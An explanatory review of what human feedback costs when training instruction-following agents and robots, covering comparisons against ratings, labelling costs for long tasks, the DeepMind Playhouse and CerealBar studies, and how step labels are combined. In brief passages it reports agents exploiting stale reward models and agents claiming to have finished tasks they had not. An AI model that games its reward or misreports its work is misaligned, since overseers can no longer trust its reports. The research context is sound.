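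Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and human judges compared the picked answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When the judges chose between answers directly, the language model won 33.9% of the time on its own, 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the choices model. When they rated each answer separately, the ratings model produced a slightly larger gain than the choices model, 5 points compared with 4.3.

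Which kind of feedback teaches more can depend on how researchers measure success, because a test made of choices may favour a model trained on choices. RewardBench is such a test, so the strong result for ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference is more convincing. White and colleagues avoided this problem for Cheetah and Swimmer by measuring success with the simulator's own reward.

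## Why labels for multi-step instructions cost more

The judges in most of these studies watched clips of a second or two, or read a pair of chatbot answers. By 2026, researchers were giving agents much longer tasks. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected computer and phone runs of up to 100 steps, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave language models office tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average.

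Labels for multi-step instructions cost more for seven reasons. Some affect comparative feedback more, and others affect evaluative feedback more. To quantify them, suppose the household robot takes 18 seconds per step, so a five-step instruction takes 90 seconds.

### Watching time

Judges take about four seconds to compare two 1.5-second clips, but they need 180 seconds just to watch two 90-second runs one after the other. Either answer gives at most one bit of information. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task, which would take about 47 minutes at four seconds each and 35 hours at 180 seconds each.

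A mark on a single run needs half as much watching, unless judges can follow both runs of a pair side by side.

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) timed people as they compared complete runs of a simulated robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. Twelve people took an average of 15.4 minutes to compare 36 pairs, or 26 seconds per pair. In a larger study, 21 people watched the videos side by side and took 1,350 seconds to compare 115 pairs, or 12 seconds per pair. Twelve seconds is only three times as long as people took to compare 1.5-second clips. But moving one can is a short task, and the 115 pairs came from 30 runs, so each run appeared more than seven times on average and the judges probably came to recognise it.

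These judges were also less reliable than they thought, giving the same answer 79% of the time when a pair came up again. Another 21 people used an interface that highlighted key moments and unusual features of each run. They took 16 seconds per pair and repeated their answers 89% of the time, but the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly.

Office work takes far longer to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare deliverables such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents without knowing who or what had produced them. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. At median wages, the grading cost $86 and the work cost $361.

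*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The GDPval figures support this, but judging a task's output still took about 27% as long as doing the task. Scoring one language model required nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the total was about 2,000 hours, or somewhat less where an expert ranked several deliverables together.

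### Ties

If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the robot completes a five-step instruction in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of its runs. If p is the chance of a complete run, the probability that exactly one run in a pair succeeds is 2p(1 − p). The last column below shows the time needed to watch a pair divided by this probability.

| Steps in the instruction | Complete runs | Pairs with exactly one complete run | Watching time per such pair |
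|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | 44% | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 11% | 19% | 31 minutes |
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 9 hours |

One-step instructions also produce many ties, because both runs usually succeed. With ten steps, nearly all ties are between two failures. Going from five steps to ten doubles the length of each run but more than quadruples the cost of a decisive pair.

This affects comparative feedback more if judges count only complete success. Comparing 100 runs of a ten-step instruction in 50 pairs would give about ten decisive answers. Marking the same runs as successes or failures would give about 11 successes and 89 failures, and a reward model could learn from more than 900 pairings of a success with a failure. These pairings provide much less information than 900 separate comparisons because they all share the same 11 successes, but they use every run.

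Comparative and evaluative feedback both work poorly early in training, when the robot rarely completes a whole instruction. If each step succeeds half the time, the robot completes a five-step instruction in 3% of its runs, and a judge has to watch for 48 minutes on average to see one success.

Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting runs from agents of four model families that differed in ability, and 43% of their final set were successes. A researcher training a single policy has less control over the share of successes.

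### One label for every step

A ten-step run lasts 180 seconds. If the robot acts 20 times a second, a single label covers 3,600 actions, compared with 25 in one of the Atari clips from 2017. Under the same assumptions, a failed ten-step run contains 2.2 failed steps on average, and the label "failure" does not identify any of them.

The evidence about any one step also gets weaker as the instruction gets longer. Suppose rinsing the cup is the third of ten steps. Runs in which the robot rinses the cup succeed completely only 13% of the time, because the other nine steps must succeed too. Runs without rinsing never succeed completely. To learn that rinsing matters, the reward model has to detect the difference between 13% and 0%. With five steps, the difference would be between 41% and 0%.

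Marking a whole run as a success rewards its wasted steps along with the useful ones. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling the steps of AI agents, describes a run that reaches a correct answer after eight wasted search cycles. *CUARewardBench* (2025) reports both bad actions in successful computer-use runs and good actions in failed ones.

In reward modelling, people judge only outcomes and leave credit assignment to the agent, which Leike and colleagues counted as an advantage. This keeps each label cheap, but the learner then needs more labels to work out how each step contributed to the outcome.

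People often cannot locate the fault either. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read long records of failed runs by AI agents and named the step that caused each failure. Two students reading the same record named the same step in 40.3% of cases, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports better agreement for coding agents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the critical step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But its annotators were the researchers, who had the correct solution and each studied all the runs of a given task, so the better labels took more work per task.

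A comparison can avoid some of this difficulty. If two runs are the same except that the robot rinses the cup in one of them, the judge's choice shows the value of rinsing, while a failure mark on the run without rinsing could refer to anything in it. Comparisons lose this advantage when the runs differ in more than one respect, as long runs usually do.

### Too many instructions

A robot that knows 20 subtasks, such as rinsing a cup or closing a drawer, can receive 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 different five-step instructions, even if no instruction repeats a subtask. Watching one 90-second run for each instruction would take 46,512 hours. Watching a pair of runs for each would take 93,024 hours, or about 47 years of full-time work. There are over 670 billion such ten-step instructions.

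Nobody plans to label every multi-step instruction, so a reward model will mostly score instructions for which it has no labels. Its designers have to decide how many labelled examples are enough. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) write in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that systems trained on trajectories paired with language need "enormous datasets" and still struggle with long or unfamiliar instructions. They cite earlier work for this and do not measure how labelling effort grows with the length of an instruction.

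Covering many instructions is harder with comparative feedback than with evaluative feedback. Each comparison needs two runs of the same instruction, so labellers who watch the same number of runs cover half as many instructions. Comparisons also don't set a zero point for the scores, so each instruction's scores can shift by a different amount without changing which run is preferred, whereas "success" means the same thing for every instruction.

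### Ranking incomplete runs

Suppose a robot is told to wipe the table, close a drawer and turn off the stove. In one run it completes only the first two steps, and in another only the third. A judge who counts completed steps will prefer the first run, as will one who looks at how far the robot got before its first mistake. But the owner may well prefer the second run, in which the robot turned off the stove.

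When each of two runs completes a step that the other misses, judges need a rule for deciding which run is better. If every step succeeds independently 80% of the time, this happens in 31% of pairs for a five-step instruction and 67% for a ten-step one. Without a common rule, the labels reflect a mixture of the judges' own rules.

Judges may also change their rule while labelling. One participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, because he believed it couldn't pick up a fallen can. He changed his priorities after seeing it do so.

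Labellers giving evaluative feedback can avoid the question if they mark only success or failure, since both runs fail. Labellers giving comparative feedback can avoid it only by declaring a tie, so the problem affects comparative feedback more. But a scale with partial credit brings the same difficulty back to evaluative feedback. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a test based on business cases, reports that graders sometimes applied different thresholds for partial credit to the same answer.

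*ResearchRubrics* (2025) had people and language models grade research reports against detailed criteria. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.53 and 0.57 when they could mark a criterion as partly satisfied, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they could only mark it as satisfied or not. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. However, some of the gap arises because three grades leave more room for disagreement than two.

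### Wording, checking and repeated labels

Someone has to write each instruction, or at least check that it makes sense. Sun and colleagues' annotators wrote about 1,500 candidate instructions. Other annotators removed those that were ambiguous, impossible to answer or unrelated to what the computer could do, leaving about 800. The researchers found that instructions involving several applications were the hardest to specify. In GDPval, each task went through an average of five human reviews, and the graders still considered about 8% of the 220 published tasks underspecified. Writing and checking an instruction costs the same for comparative and evaluative feedback, and the cost per label falls if many runs share the instruction.

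Judges also have to compare the wording of the instruction with what the agent did. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), six web-agent researchers went through the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run before marking it for success, side effects and repetition. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a later check in which another expert reviewed 30 of the better runs from this collection and found 8 false positives. In one of them, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. This mistake is easy to miss in a long record because the agent did find a screenshot.

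Vague wording causes more problems for evaluative feedback than for comparative feedback. If an instruction says to rinse a cup, a judge who marks a single run has to decide how much water counts as a rinse. A judge who compares two runs can often say which cup was rinsed better without deciding this.

Because mistakes and disagreements are common, careful projects collect several labels for each run. Sun and colleagues had three annotators independently label each of 1,128 runs, producing 3,384 labels. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together, and the project discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. The process took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run in the final set.

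Comparisons of long outputs also need several judges per pair. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, and agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life. If each pair has a correct answer and experts make independent errors, this agreement rate implies that each expert is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time, which is nine percentage points higher for three times the price.

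Sun and colleagues' annotators agreed more often, with any two giving the same mark to 83.3% of runs. Judging whether a computer task is finished is less subjective than judging which of two reports is better, so the higher agreement does not show that marking works better than comparing for long tasks.

Expensive labels can still be inconsistent. In *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent records, people with computer science expertise marked and classified the errors for $12.66 per record. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the labels because annotators sometimes marked related errors in different places, and some of their written reasons contradicted the text they had marked. Annotators also had to choose between overlapping categories, such as "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance".

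### Labels that go out of date

A reward model needs new labels as the policy changes, because an agent can learn to exploit a model that no longer receives them, as Ibarz and colleagues found on Atari. Suppose each round of training needs 500 new comparisons. Judging them takes 33 minutes with 1.5-second clips and 25 hours with 90-second runs. Over ten rounds, the long runs would take 250 hours.

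Long instructions also delay the most useful labels. If each step of a five-step instruction succeeds half the time, the robot completes the first four steps and gets a fair chance at the fifth in 6% of its runs. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, this rises to 41%. Early labels therefore mostly cover the early steps, and judges can say little about the last step until the policy improves.

Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that providing feedback in time could be "prohibitively expensive" unless the agent helped decide when feedback was needed, but they gave no figure for the cost.

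Old comparisons and old scores both lose relevance, but scores can also lose their meaning if judges become stricter as the robot improves. A comparison between two old runs stays valid however good later runs are, and so does a success label if the definition of success stays fixed.

### Measured costs and asserted costs

Most papers that call human labels expensive do not report how much the labels cost or how long the work took. Four of the projects above recorded time or prices for behaviour longer than a clip.

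| Project | What people judged | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Two runs of a robot arm moving a can | 12 to 26 seconds per pair | Not reported |
| *TRAIL* | Errors in one record of an agent's work | 30 to 40 minutes | $12.66 |
| Sun and colleagues | Success of one computer or phone task | 43 minutes per run, for three labels plus reviews | Not reported |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Pieces of professional work, compared | 109 minutes for an expert's first grading | $86 |

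The TRAIL price is a real payment that works out to $19 to $25 an hour. The GDPval price is an estimate based on median wages, and the researchers think it is too low for such experienced people. At the TRAIL rate, the 800 hours that Sun and colleagues report would cost between $15,000 and $20,000.

The 2017 estimate of $36 for 5,000 comparisons works out to 0.7 cents per label, so one TRAIL record cost about 1,750 times as much. Most of the difference comes from time, since a record took nearly 600 times as long to label as a comparison of two clips, while hourly pay was about three times as high. The ratio compares different kinds of work, because a TRAIL annotator marked, classified and explained every error in a record instead of making a single choice.

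None of the four projects varied the length of the instruction while keeping the judges and the type of task the same. They show that labelling long work can take from minutes to hours, but not how much of that time is due to the number of steps. For example, an expert may need two hours to read a legal document because of the law in it, however many steps the instruction has.

An older and often larger-sounding estimate comes from a footnote by Leike and colleagues. They put the total length of all films over 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database at about 500,000 hours. Assuming that annotation takes ten times as long as the film and costs $10 an hour, they arrived at

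500,000 × 10 × $10 = $50 million

This comes to $100 per hour of film, assuming both the factor of ten and the wage. The footnote estimates the cost of describing existing films in words, so that a system could learn about human intentions from them, not the cost of judging an agent's attempts at an instruction.

Other statements about cost are only assertions. Leike and colleagues call it "very difficult and expensive" to reward an agent for writing a fantasy novel, because someone would have to read each novel. Sun and colleagues write that annotators cannot check computer-use runs at the scale that training requires. Their figures make this plausible, since 100,000 runs at 43 minutes each would take over 70,000 hours. However, a project that accepted one label per run would need far less time.

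In Lyu and colleagues' study, people who compared robot runs with the ordinary interface rated the mental challenge at 3.28 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and tended to agree that the work was easy. These ratings are at odds with the paper's introduction, which refers to a "huge cognitive labor cost" for people who make such comparisons. Participants also found the work boring, which may matter more over thousands of pairs than it did over 115.

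### The case against the cost claim

The number of possible instructions matters much less if a reward model can generalise. In 2018, Leike and colleagues wrote that the amount of feedback needed depends on how well the model handles situations outside its data. They also suggested that an agent that has learned broad concepts from real-world tasks might need relatively little feedback to learn what people want.

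Li and colleagues show one way to reduce the number of labels. Their system learns from labelled trajectories to detect basic properties of a state, such as whether the agent is at a red object or a triangle. The user then writes the instruction as a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which parts are complete and gives the reward, so nobody has to judge a run of that particular instruction. For an instruction to visit a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle, the machine moves on each time the agent completes the current part and gives a reward of 1 at the end.

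In a simple grid world and a simulated robotics task, this approach worked for combinations that never appeared in the labelled data, while methods that did not use the structure of the instructions failed. With this approach, the household robot would need trained detectors for 20 subtasks instead of labels for 1,860,480 instructions.

The saving depends on training data that records whether every property holds in every state, which is far more detailed than one mark per run. The instruction must also be in a formal language, so someone or something has to translate "rinse the cup" into properties that the system can detect.

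If one failed step makes the whole run a failure, an evaluative judge can stop watching there. With an 80% chance of success at each step, the judge watches 4.5 steps of a ten-step run on average, which takes 80 seconds instead of 180. Stopping early saves less time on five-step runs, which take an average of 60 seconds to watch instead of 90.

Annotators can stop at a mistake only if the robot cannot go back and repair it. Sun and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent reached the right result after detours, so their annotators had to keep reading. The annotators also had to check every screenshot, thought and action, because an agent may report that it has finished a task when it has not.

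Partial credit makes better use of the time judges spend watching. If they count completed steps instead of checking only for complete success, the share of tied pairs falls from 81% to 22% for ten-step instructions and from 56% to 32% for five-step ones. But counting treats all steps as equally valuable, so it would still rank an attempt that wiped the table and closed the drawer above one that only dealt with the stove.

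The evidence that partial credit confuses judges is also mixed. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators could mark each written criterion for a research report as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Their agreement before resolving differences was 0.841, measured by kappa. But the 12 reports required 3,695 checks, or about 308 per report, and the protocol called for two people to make each one.

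Raters agree most on tasks that experts can divide into plain facts. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, uses pass-or-fail checks such as whether a calculated value is within a set tolerance or a required field is present. Human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The researchers had selected substantive requirements of this kind for the experts to check, and they expect near-unanimity from objective rules. "Put the cup on the shelf" can become such a check quite easily, but "rinse it" needs an agreed standard first.

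## Two systems trained on human judgements of instructed behaviour

In 2022, two research groups used human feedback to train agents that follow instructions in simulated 3D worlds. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team asked raters to mark recordings of the agent. Alane Suhr and Yoav Artzi collected live feedback from the people giving the instructions.

### Why DeepMind gave up comparing whole runs

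The agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* controlled a figure in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and toys. In each five-minute episode, a person called the setter made requests or asked questions, and the agent tried to respond. Setters chose their own requests or worked from a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something".

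Under the 2017 method, a judge would have compared two of these episodes. But the setter might ask for a row of yellow fruit in one, and for the colour of a rack in a different room in the other. The team calls this an "apples vs. oranges" choice. The problem is rare with language models, because a developer can give a model the same prompt twice and compare the answers. In the Playhouse, the researchers could have restarted the same room and asked the setter to repeat the interaction, but the setter responds to what the agent does, so two long interactions soon diverge even from the same start. A real robot's surroundings are even harder to reset.

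*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a case for having judges compare answers to different prompts. It points out that the mathematics does not require two answers to share a prompt, and argues that answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which should make the better one easier to pick. Such comparisons would also put the scores for different instructions on a common scale.

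This argument assumes that judges are equally sensitive to a gap in quality whether or not the two runs are alike. If judges are half as sensitive when the runs differ, a gap twice as large is no easier to judge and the advantage disappears. The Interactive Agents Team believed that dissimilar runs are harder to judge, but they based this on their experience with the Playhouse rather than a measurement.

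### How a mark becomes a preference

Raters watched each recording from the agent's viewpoint, alongside the dialogue, and could move back and forth through it. They clicked to mark moments of progress or regression. Under the guidelines for the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earned a positive mark, while wandering into another room or knocking over other objects earned a negative one.

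The reward model gives a number U(t), the utility, to everything that has happened in the run up to time t, including the dialogue. Training takes two moments from the same run, an earlier t₁ and a later t₂, and looks at the marks between them:

loss = −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if all the marks are positive

loss = −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if all the marks are negative

loss = C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² if there are no marks

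Here σ is the logistic function and C sets the weight of unmarked stretches. The first two lines are the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with two moments in place of two clips, so the team calls the method inter-temporal Bradley–Terry. Training skips any pair of moments with both positive and negative marks between them.

Suppose the cup robot picks up the cup at 20 seconds and drops it at 35 seconds, and a rater marks the pickup positive and the drop negative. The model currently gives utilities of 0.2 at 10 seconds, 1.2 at 30 seconds and 0.7 at 40 seconds. The loss is 0.31 for the pair at 10 and 30 seconds and 0.47 for the pair at 30 and 40 seconds. Training skips the pair at 10 and 40 seconds, because the rater has not indicated whether a cup on the floor is worse than a cup on the table.

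The reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

In the example, the robot earns 1.0 between 10 and 30 seconds and loses 0.5 in the next ten. The undiscounted rewards for a whole run sum to its final utility minus its initial utility. A constant added to every utility cancels out in both the loss and the reward, so the method avoids the unknown reward per step that remains when judges compare clips of equal length. The penalty on unmarked stretches also stops the utility from rising just because time passes.

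The team describes the method as a bridge between the two kinds of feedback. The rater watches only one run, so nobody has to arrange a similar one for comparison, and each mark counts as a preference, so the rater doesn't need a numerical scale. The disadvantage is that no label directly compares one run with another.

The researchers also treated the same marks as purely evaluative. They trained a second model to predict whether a rater would give a positive mark, a negative mark or none at each step, and used its predictions of +1, −1 or 0 directly as rewards. Agents trained this way did better than the original agent but significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility. Researchers rarely interpret the same human labels in two ways. However, the two models also had different output networks, so the interpretation of the marks may not explain the whole difference in performance.

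### Five million marks

The agent had first learned to imitate people playing the same game in pairs. Raters then placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode, or one every 21 seconds. Some episodes showed only people, and in others a second person took control whenever the agent was failing.

At five minutes each, the episodes add up to about 30,400 hours of recorded interaction. The paper does not report how long the raters worked. They could skip through a recording in less than five minutes or rewind and take longer, and some episodes had several raters. Recording each episode also took five minutes of at least one setter's time.

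The team added training examples without collecting more human labels. For a third of the episodes, on average, they swapped in an instruction from another episode or shuffled the agent's spoken answers, then treated the result as incorrect behaviour. This trained the reward model to judge the same movements as right or wrong depending on the instruction.

They also reused recorded episodes to train the agent by reinforcement learning. They recreated the room from an episode and replayed everything the setter had said and done, while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter can't respond, so this doesn't teach the agent to ask useful questions.

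In live tests, people judged 89% of the trained agent's interactions successful, which is about 93% of the success rate for human players in the same role. On the "Position" task, in which the agent must put one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained by imitation alone. A program checked success on this task, and the agent never received the program's score as a reward. The improvement was smaller for answering questions than for moving and handling objects.

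The researchers also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, including "Position". These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on requests taken from real episodes, so the human marks contained information that the programmed rewards lacked.

The tests provide little evidence about long instructions. In the live evaluation, setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions in five minutes, so most were short. The team also published the requests from a separate test, in which people judged recorded attempts. Only two of these requests contain the words "and then". In one, the agent must put a paper roll in the bathtub and then lift a bar of soap. Some of the other requests, such as building a tower from four objects, also need several moves.

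To improve further on tower building alone, the team collected and marked 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent, and then collected and marked another 66,000 with that one. The agent from the second round scored higher than people did on this task. If these episodes also lasted five minutes each, the two rounds contain about 10,000 hours of interaction.

### The team's warning about long tasks

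The researchers warn that their method may struggle with what they call long-horizon preferences. Raters may mark what is easy to judge at the time, and every mark counts equally, so entering the bedroom carries as much weight as putting the duck on the shelf. If raters misjudge the intermediate steps, the agent may avoid an action that often looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, a robot carrying a cup may have to put it on the floor to open a cupboard. If raters usually mark putting a cup on the floor as a regression, the robot may never open the cupboard.

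Collecting judgements of longer stretches of behaviour, which the team considers the obvious solution, leaves the agent with few rewards to learn from, so the credit assignment problem returns.

The training settings also favoured short-term rewards. With the team's discount factor of 0.96, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one. Better marks alone might therefore not have produced an agent that plans far ahead.

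### Live feedback from users

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) uses a game called CerealBar, in which two players move around a 3D world collecting sets of matching cards. The leader, always a person, types instructions. The follower, here the agent, can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stop to show it has finished.

While the follower acted, the leader could press a "good" or "bad" button at any time. The system subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for human reaction time, and attached the mark to the action under way at the adjusted time. If one action started at 1.0 seconds and the next at 2.0, a press at 2.1 seconds counted towards the first. When an action received several marks, the system used the sign of their sum. Leaders could also "reboot" a follower that was going badly wrong,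 and a reboot counted as a bad mark.

About 63% of actions received a mark directly. To use more of the data, the researchers gave each unmarked action the mark of the next marked one, if that came within eight actions. They didn't carry back bad marks on stopping, because stopping too early doesn't make the earlier actions wrong. With these rules, 82% of actions had a mark, and about 7% of the marks were wrong, as before.

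Training used no reward model. It made actions that users marked as good more likely and those marked as bad less likely, using an update close to that of COACH, without adding up future rewards. The update for an old mark shrank if the policy had since become less likely to choose that action. For example, if an action's probability had fallen from 0.5 when the user marked it to 0.05, its mark had a tenth of the original weight. This stopped old bad marks from continuing to push down the probability of actions the policy already rarely chose.

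The first agent learned from 8,790 instructions in games between people. Over 11 rounds, the researchers put an agent into play, collected feedback, and trained a new agent from scratch on all the data so far. The rounds produced 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost $15,944.45. The share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly, as judged by crowdworkers on samples from each round, rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Most of the gain came in the first six rounds.

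Users might also have learned to give instructions the agent could handle. To check this, the researchers ran the first and last agents side by side at the end, without telling users which one they had. The first agent now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so users' adaptation accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement.

However, the mix of instructions also changed. The share involving several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and the share involving just one rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, though the average length stayed about the same. Suhr and Artzi suggest that users avoided multi-card instructions because these were hard for the agent and one error could lead to others. A system that learns from instructions its users choose may therefore collect the least feedback on the ones it handles worst.

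A second experiment compared several versions of the method over shorter periods. Throwing away the bad marks slowed learning. In the fourth round, accuracy was 76.8% without them and 81.0% with them. Spreading marks to earlier actions helped only slightly. An agent that started with about a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but users rated only 2% of its first-round games positively.

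The researchers also trained one version on extra games between people instead of feedback. The two kinds of data improved the agent by about the same amount per game. Feedback should be cheaper because it needs one person per game instead of two.

### Who judges, when and at what cost

| | Interactive Agents Team | Suhr and Artzi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A rater watching a recording | The user who gave the instruction |
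| Time of judgement | Afterwards, with the option to rewind | While the agent acts |
| Amount | 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes | Marks on actions in 3,368 games |
| Result of training | A reward model, then a policy | A policy only |
| Reported cost | None | $15,944.45 |

The user in CerealBar knows what the instruction meant, while a rater has to work it out from the dialogue. But a rater can see how an action turned out before marking it. A live user has to react within seconds while playing the game.

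Live marks need no extra viewing time, because the user is watching anyway. But the users in this study were paid workers who had to give feedback on more than 75% of their instructions to join and stay in a better-paid group, so the study doesn't show how much feedback unpaid users would give.

The total cost is 34 cents per instruction. Workers earned $21.85 an hour on average, so the total would pay for at most about 730 hours of work. The DeepMind recordings last about 40 times as long, but live feedback isn't necessarily 40 times as efficient, because CerealBar has five actions and one kind of goal, while Playhouse agents had to answer questions and handle objects on request.

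DeepMind's reward model can score any number of further attempts without new labels, at least while the agent behaves much as it did in the recordings. Suhr and Artzi had no reward model, so they needed users for every round of improvement. In both systems, people judged small steps in carrying out mostly short instructions, and the agents could already follow many instructions before they received any feedback.

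### Instructed agents in 2025 and 2026

More recent agents rely less on large collections of human marks. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent trained partly in the same Playhouse and partly in several commercial video games. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, and then from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success. People judged whether recorded runs succeeded and which of two runs did better, but the team used these judgements to evaluate the agent and calibrate reward models. Most of those runs had a fixed instruction and started from a saved game, which removes much of the "apples vs. oranges" problem of comparing runs with different instructions and starting points.

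When SIMA 2 practised in a new game, Google's Gemini model set the tasks and scored the attempts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small set of human preferences to adjust Gemini's scoring instructions.

One label per run can now be enough to improve a physical robot that has already had extensive training. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People labelled the outcome of each run and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A separate network learned to predict how close the robot was to finishing, and the system used changes in this prediction to tell good actions from bad ones. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many runs in the same time and failed about half as often. People didn't have to judge every intermediate step, but the robots had already trained on tens of thousands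 of hours of demonstrations.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of comparing moments within a run. Annotators identify stalls, setbacks and recoveries in robot runs. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the model learns that progress was lower after the drop than either before it or after the recovery. As in the DeepMind system, the robot's extra reward depends on the change in predicted progress.

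Nie and colleagues compared this method with preferences between whole runs, which the DeepMind team had not done. They trained reward models on the same additional runs, then used the models to train agents on four simulated tasks. The agents' average success rate over training was 36.7% with comparisons inside runs, 19.4% with preferences between runs and 19.6% with neither, so the preferences between runs added nothing here. All three reward models also learned from successful runs, with elapsed time as a rough measure of progress. When the researchers left out this signal in the later stage of training, the model's scores for a whole run varied by only about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left almost no reward to learn from.

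Annotating five flawed runs for each real-robot task took about one minute of human effort. That minute covers only adapting an existing reward model to a new task. To build the model, people had already inspected about 100,000 robot recordings and annotated the ones they kept, while a language model annotated the same recordings separately.

Annotators for *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robot runs, use a closely related method. They watch the whole run with its instruction, then divide it into stretches of rising or falling progress, so every part gets a label. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses mismatched instructions as negative examples, as DeepMind did three years earlier.

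Reward models that score every step still do not reliably distinguish real progress from the normal course of a run. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough for choosing between finished runs. But scores during a run tracked how far it had gone more closely than what the robot had achieved, and no system gave a warning when the decisive moment was not visible on camera. If the cup robot goes through the usual movements at the sink with the tap off, such a model may still reward it for rinsing.

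Work on learning from users has largely moved to language models, where a follow-up message can replace a button press as feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows a model the user's next message, checks how this would have changed the model's previous answer, and trains the model to answer that way without seeing the message. On real conversations, this improved instruction following without any labelling. But a message is harder to interpret than a button press. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a single message may justify several changes that apply in different situations, or give no reliable reason to change anything.

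*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from feedback after each task without changing their network weights. The weakest feedback in the study is one bit indicating success or failure, which a customer could supply by confirming that a problem has been solved. In the experiment, a program supplied this bit by checking the final state of a database, so the agents never had to deal with customers who answer wrongly or not at all.

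## Judging steps instead of whole runs

A judge who watches a robot fail at a long instruction often knows which part went wrong, but a success-or-failure mark doesn't record that. Suppose the household robot's owner now says, "take the cup from the table, rinse it, dry it, put it on the shelf and close the cupboard". An outcome label is one mark for the whole run, while step labels are separate marks for each of the five parts.

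If each step of a five-step instruction succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a label for the whole run gives 0.9 bits of information, and labels for all five steps give 3.6. Naming only the first step that failed gives 2.4 bits. A judge checking whether the run succeeded has to watch as far as the first failure, so naming it takes almost no extra time.

### Combining the labels

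A learning algorithm can use step labels directly as rewards for each step. Choosing between whole runs requires a single score for each run, usually the product, the minimum or the sum of its step scores.

With yes-or-no labels, the product and the minimum are both 1 if every part succeeded and 0 otherwise. If one run completes only the first three parts and another only the first two, the product and the minimum are 0 for both runs, while the sum is 3 for the first and 2 for the second.

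Reward models usually output probabilities instead, and then the three rules can each give a different result. The second column of the table gives a model's estimate of the probability that the robot completed each part.

| Run | Scores for the five parts | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 3.65 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 3.50 |
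| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

In run A, the robot clearly leaves the cupboard open. In run B, the robot's arm blocks the camera during the last two parts, and in run C the whole video is blurred. The sum ranks A first, the product ranks B first and the minimum ranks C first.

The product is the chance of a complete run if the five estimates are independent. In run C they may not be, because one dirty lens causes all the doubt. If the parts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all five succeeded could be as high as the lowest score, which is 0.5 for run C, but no higher.

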